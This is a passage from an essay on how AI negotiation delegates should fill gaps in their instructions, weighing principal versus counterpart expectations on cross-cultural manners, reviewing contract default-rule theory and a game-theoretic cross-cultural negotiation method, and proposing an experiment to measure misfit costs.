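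Even a delegate that cares only about Chicago should take some account of her loss, because part of it comes back to the firm through higher prices or slower service. If k is the share that comes back, courtesy pays for Chicago when

10k > 4, that is, when k > 0.4.

With a supplier the firm uses every year, k may well be above 0.4. On a single small order it may be close to zero, and then someone has to decide whose expectations matter more.

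The case for putting the principal's preferences first is that he pays for the delegate, bears the consequences of the deal and is legally entitled to his agent's obedience. If he wanted speed, a delegate that spent three days on introductions would be using his time without permission. The sales manager has her own company to protect her interests, and she can sell to somebody else.

*A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) could support favouring the stronger party instead. Many gaps concern purely distributive questions, such as the price, where one side's gain is the other's loss and no answer is best for both together. Ben-Shahar argues for filling these gaps as the parties themselves would have, which means favouring the one with more bargaining power. By this reasoning, a large buyer's habits would prevail over a small supplier's.

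But manners are not purely distributive if Osaka would lose 10 from rudeness and Chicago would lose 4 from courtesy. If the two bargained over manners, they would choose courtesy whichever of them was stronger, and Chicago could ask for a slightly lower price in return. Ben-Shahar's rule would apply only if both sides cared about manners roughly equally, or if nobody could tell which of them cared more.

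The first argument for a default that suits the counterpart is that she would find it harder to change. The manager in Chicago can turn off the courtesies by adding one sentence to his instructions, but the sales manager can't edit those instructions. To get better treatment, she would have to criticise a customer's manners in the middle of a negotiation, which could make both sides lose face. The manager may not read the messages, so he may not notice that the delegate has offended her until she stops replying. If defaults are meant to save people the trouble of opting out, the default on manners should suit the person who would find it harder to opt out.

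Both cases are convincing for some gaps and not for others, so it seems best to divide the gaps by type.

| What the instructions leave open | Whose expectations decide |
|---|---|
| Price limit, authority to sign, deadlines, what stays confidential | The principal's |
| Forms of address, order of topics, amount of explanation | The counterpart's, unless the principal has said otherwise |
| Lies, unauthorised promises, bribes and personal threats | Neither side's, because the fixed minimum applies |

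The delegate should change some of the principal's defaults only when the principal explicitly tells it to. Porat and Strahilevitz discuss a similar case, the landlord's implied promise that a home is fit to live in. They accept that this promise may be too important for a court to drop just because data suggest that a certain kind of tenant wouldn't have wanted to pay for it. Similarly, the delegate shouldn't reveal the Chicago firm's deadline until the manager says it may, even if most firms of its size don't mind.

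Setting the pace is difficult because a delay costs the principal money and haste offends the counterpart. The manager could set a time limit for preliminaries, such as three days, and let the sales manager use as much of it as she likes. If he hasn't set one, the delegate can calculate it by working back from the delivery date.

Courtesy often takes no extra time. The delegate can thank the sales manager, introduce the firm and attach the specification and quantities to the same message, so that she can turn to the terms when she is ready. But a single message can't give her the preliminary exchange, so courtesy and speed still conflict when a counterpart wants to know the firm before she discusses anything.

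### For and against a single default

A single default is predictable. The Osaka company may sell to forty customers who all use AI delegates, and if the delegates all opened the same way, its staff would have to learn to read them only once. Schwartz and Scott similarly argue in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that a rule accepted by parties in many trades has to work almost without regard to context. For example, a court needs to know only the contract price and the market price to award market damages. "Say whether a figure is final" would work equally well as a default in Osaka and in Cairo, whereas the success of "Exchange two friendly messages before mentioning price" depends much more on who is reading.

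Porat and Strahilevitz reply that personalised rules may be easier to predict than a single one, because people know what they want and can expect the rule to match it. That is plausible for a customer whose habits a large company already knows. But they are sceptical about one-off contracts between two consumers, where uncertainty would rise sharply. A new supplier is in much the same position, because even if she knows what she wants, she doesn't know what the delegate has concluded about her.

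A single default also treats everybody alike, so nobody gets a colder welcome because of a surname. But the same words can affect people differently. In the invented example, the direct default disadvantages only people who expect relational dealing, by 10 each, and the relational default disadvantages only the others, by 3 each. Still, people can see a uniform opening and ask for something else, whereas they may never learn that a delegate has sorted them.

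Personalised defaults also raise a worry about stereotypes. Porat and Strahilevitz point out that every default is based on statistics, since a uniform rule assigns the average preference to everyone and a personalised rule only uses better statistics. This is correct, but people also object to being shown what a firm thinks their group is like. The engineer in Osaka could infer what the firm thinks of Japanese people from a letter adapted for them, but not from a standard letter.

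Porat and Strahilevitz also accept that accuracy isn't the only consideration in choosing a default. Most American women who marry take their husband's surname, and very few men take their wife's, but Porat and Strahilevitz reject a default that would change only wives' names because it could reinforce inequality. They are more open to a rule based on many characteristics of both men and women. A delegate that adapts to what the engineer has written, rather than to his nationality, is closer to the kind of personalisation they defend.

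The main objection to a single default is that it favours the culture it came from. If most of the people who rated a model's answers liked brisk emails, everyone else will have to adjust. But this is an objection to how developers choose a default, not to having only one. A developer who compared how much harm each default does when it doesn't fit the counterpart would pick the relational default in the example, although only a minority expects it. Doing this for real counterparts would require measurements from many countries, which nobody currently has.

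Defaults also spread to people's own writing. People in the email experiment mostly kept the style of the AI draft, and people who receive direct messages every day may start to write that way too. Suppose that all delegates use the direct default and that each year 10% of the people who still expect relational dealing give up that expectation. Their share falls from 40% to 36% in the first year and to about 21% after six, which is below the 23% at which the direct default becomes the better choice. A developer who first compared the defaults in the seventh year would therefore conclude that the original choice had been right.

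The spread of a default can be useful. A shared convention would spare both sides the guessing that leads to mismatches in the adaptation game. A relational default would spread too, and people who learned from it to write a courteous first line might not regret it. It is harder to answer the complaint that people in Osaka or Cairo had no say in choosing the convention that spread to them.

### Letting two cultures negotiate the guidelines

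One way to give several cultures a say is to have them negotiate the rules. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose Nash Consensus Negotiation, a procedure in which language models represent the cultures. The 2025 version, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, sets out the method.

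The researchers started from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, and turned its results into about 150,000 questions and answers. They used these to train eight models to answer like people in Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. Two of the models then negotiate over a disputed question. Each begins with a few guidelines that express its culture's position and proposes new ones in later rounds. A guideline's score is

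U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty.

Consistency is how similar the guideline is to the model's starting position, and acceptance is how similar it is to the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is 1 minus the guideline's similarity to the closest one the model has already proposed, which discourages repetition. A separate program measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

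Suppose a model for Chicago starts with "state the terms first". Repeating this gives a consistency of 1 and a novelty of 0. If its similarity to Osaka's guidelines is 0.2, it scores 5 + 1 + 0 = 6.0. The model then tries "thank the other side, then state the terms in the same message". If this has a similarity of 0.7 to the starting position and 0.6 to Osaka's guidelines, it scores 3.5 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 7.1, so the compromise wins. (The similarities are invented.)

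After each round, the procedure calculates weights for each side's guidelines so that neither side could raise its score by changing only its own weights. It stops when neither model can find a guideline that improves its score. In one example, models for an English-speaking and an African-Islamic culture began with different priorities, but both ended up giving the most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61).

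The researchers compared Nash Consensus Negotiation with two simpler methods, using 457 questions on which cultures disagree. In one, each model revised its answer once after considering the other culture's needs, and in the other, the models debated for several rounds. When models for the United States and Thailand debated, their conclusions drifted towards the American position. With Nash Consensus Negotiation, their conclusions were about equally far from both starting points. It also left 56% of the models' scores on ten basic values unchanged, compared with 50% under either alternative.

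The method also scored 84% on the researchers' measure of acceptance, while the alternatives scored 39% and 41%. This measure is based on how improbable the other's text is under each model before and after the negotiation. The formula printed in the 2025 version divides the final gap by the initial one, so a high score would indicate less convergence, but the researchers interpret it as more. The drift result is therefore easier to rely on.

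Zhang and colleagues have since added large-scale studies with human participants and again report better, more balanced agreements. They also trained other models on the negotiations, which reduced the measured distance between cultures by 95.53% in the best case. A smaller distance is not always better, because a model that made Iraqi and American views nearly identical could represent both badly.

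The method has further limits when applied to a delegate's manners. It handles two parties at a time, and the 2025 experiments covered seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries. One country represented each cultural region. The survey measures values and has no question about how soon a buyer should mention price.

Statements with similar wording can also contradict each other. "We discuss price on the first day" and "we never discuss price on the first day" use nearly the same words, and a program may rate them as close. Models can also raise their acceptance scores by proposing vague guidelines. Both sides would probably accept "respect the other party's customs", but the delegate can't use it to decide what to write. Developers could still use the procedure to draft possible defaults, then let people in Chicago and Osaka choose between them.

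### A test of the options

The choice between one default, several defaults and a question depends on misfit costs that nobody has measured. An experiment could measure them. Researchers would recruit people who sell for a living in four countries, for example the United States, Japan, Egypt and Mexico, and have them negotiate a valve order with an AI delegate for real money. All the delegates would use the same model, keep to the fixed minimum and disclose that they are AI systems. The researchers would assign each seller at random to a delegate that does one of the following:

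- writes directly to everyone
- writes relationally to everyone
- chooses its style by country
- begins relationally and changes only on strong evidence from the seller's messages
- asks the seller which style to use

Before being assigned, the sellers would read one opening message of each kind and say which they would rather receive. Their answers would replace the invented 60% and 40% and show how often a seller's country correctly predicts their preference. Real purchasing managers would set the price limits and deadlines, then read the transcripts and say whether they would have approved the messages. Without the managers, the test would leave out the drawbacks for the principal.

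The researchers could estimate misfit costs from choices instead of ratings. After the first order, each seller would choose between dealing with the same delegate again and switching to one that writes in the other style, with a different bonus for each option. If sellers who expect relational dealing need an extra $4 to return to the direct delegate, and sellers who expect directness need an extra $1 to return to the relational one, the first group's misfit cost is four times the second's. To compare countries, the researchers should set the bonuses in proportion to local wages, because a dollar is worth more to some participants than to others.

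They would still want ratings of subjective value, since people may continue to deal with a customer they dislike. But a 5 out of 7 may not mean the same thing in Osaka as in Chicago. Suppose sellers in Osaka rate the relational delegate 4.5 on average and sellers in Chicago rate it 5.5. The Osaka sellers may be less satisfied, or they may avoid high ratings. To check, the researchers could have everyone rate the same written description of a negotiation. If the Osaka sellers give it 4.0 on average and the Chicago sellers give it 5.0, both groups have rated the delegate half a point above the description, and there is no sign that their satisfaction differs.

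Random assignment within each country also helps. If Osaka sellers rate everything one point lower, their ratings of the direct and the relational delegate fall equally, and the difference between the two is still correct. If they used only the middle of the scale, the difference would be too small.

Translation can cause further trouble, because a question may measure its topic well in one language and badly in another. Professionals translated the survey that Yankouskaya and colleagues used and checked it by translating it back, but the consistency of answers to its three questions about loneliness still ranged from 0.65 in one country to 0.89 in another (1 is perfect consistency). Before comparing averages, the researchers should check that the questions about trust, fairness and face belong together in every country and relate to the overall score in the same way.

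The test would need about 350 sellers for each combination of delegate and country, or 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between two delegates differs between two countries by 0.3 standard deviations. KODIS had about 4,000, so a test of this size is ambitious but possible. The researchers should also report the loss from each default separately for each country, because a default with an average loss of 1.8 could lose almost nothing in Japan and nearly 3 in the United States.
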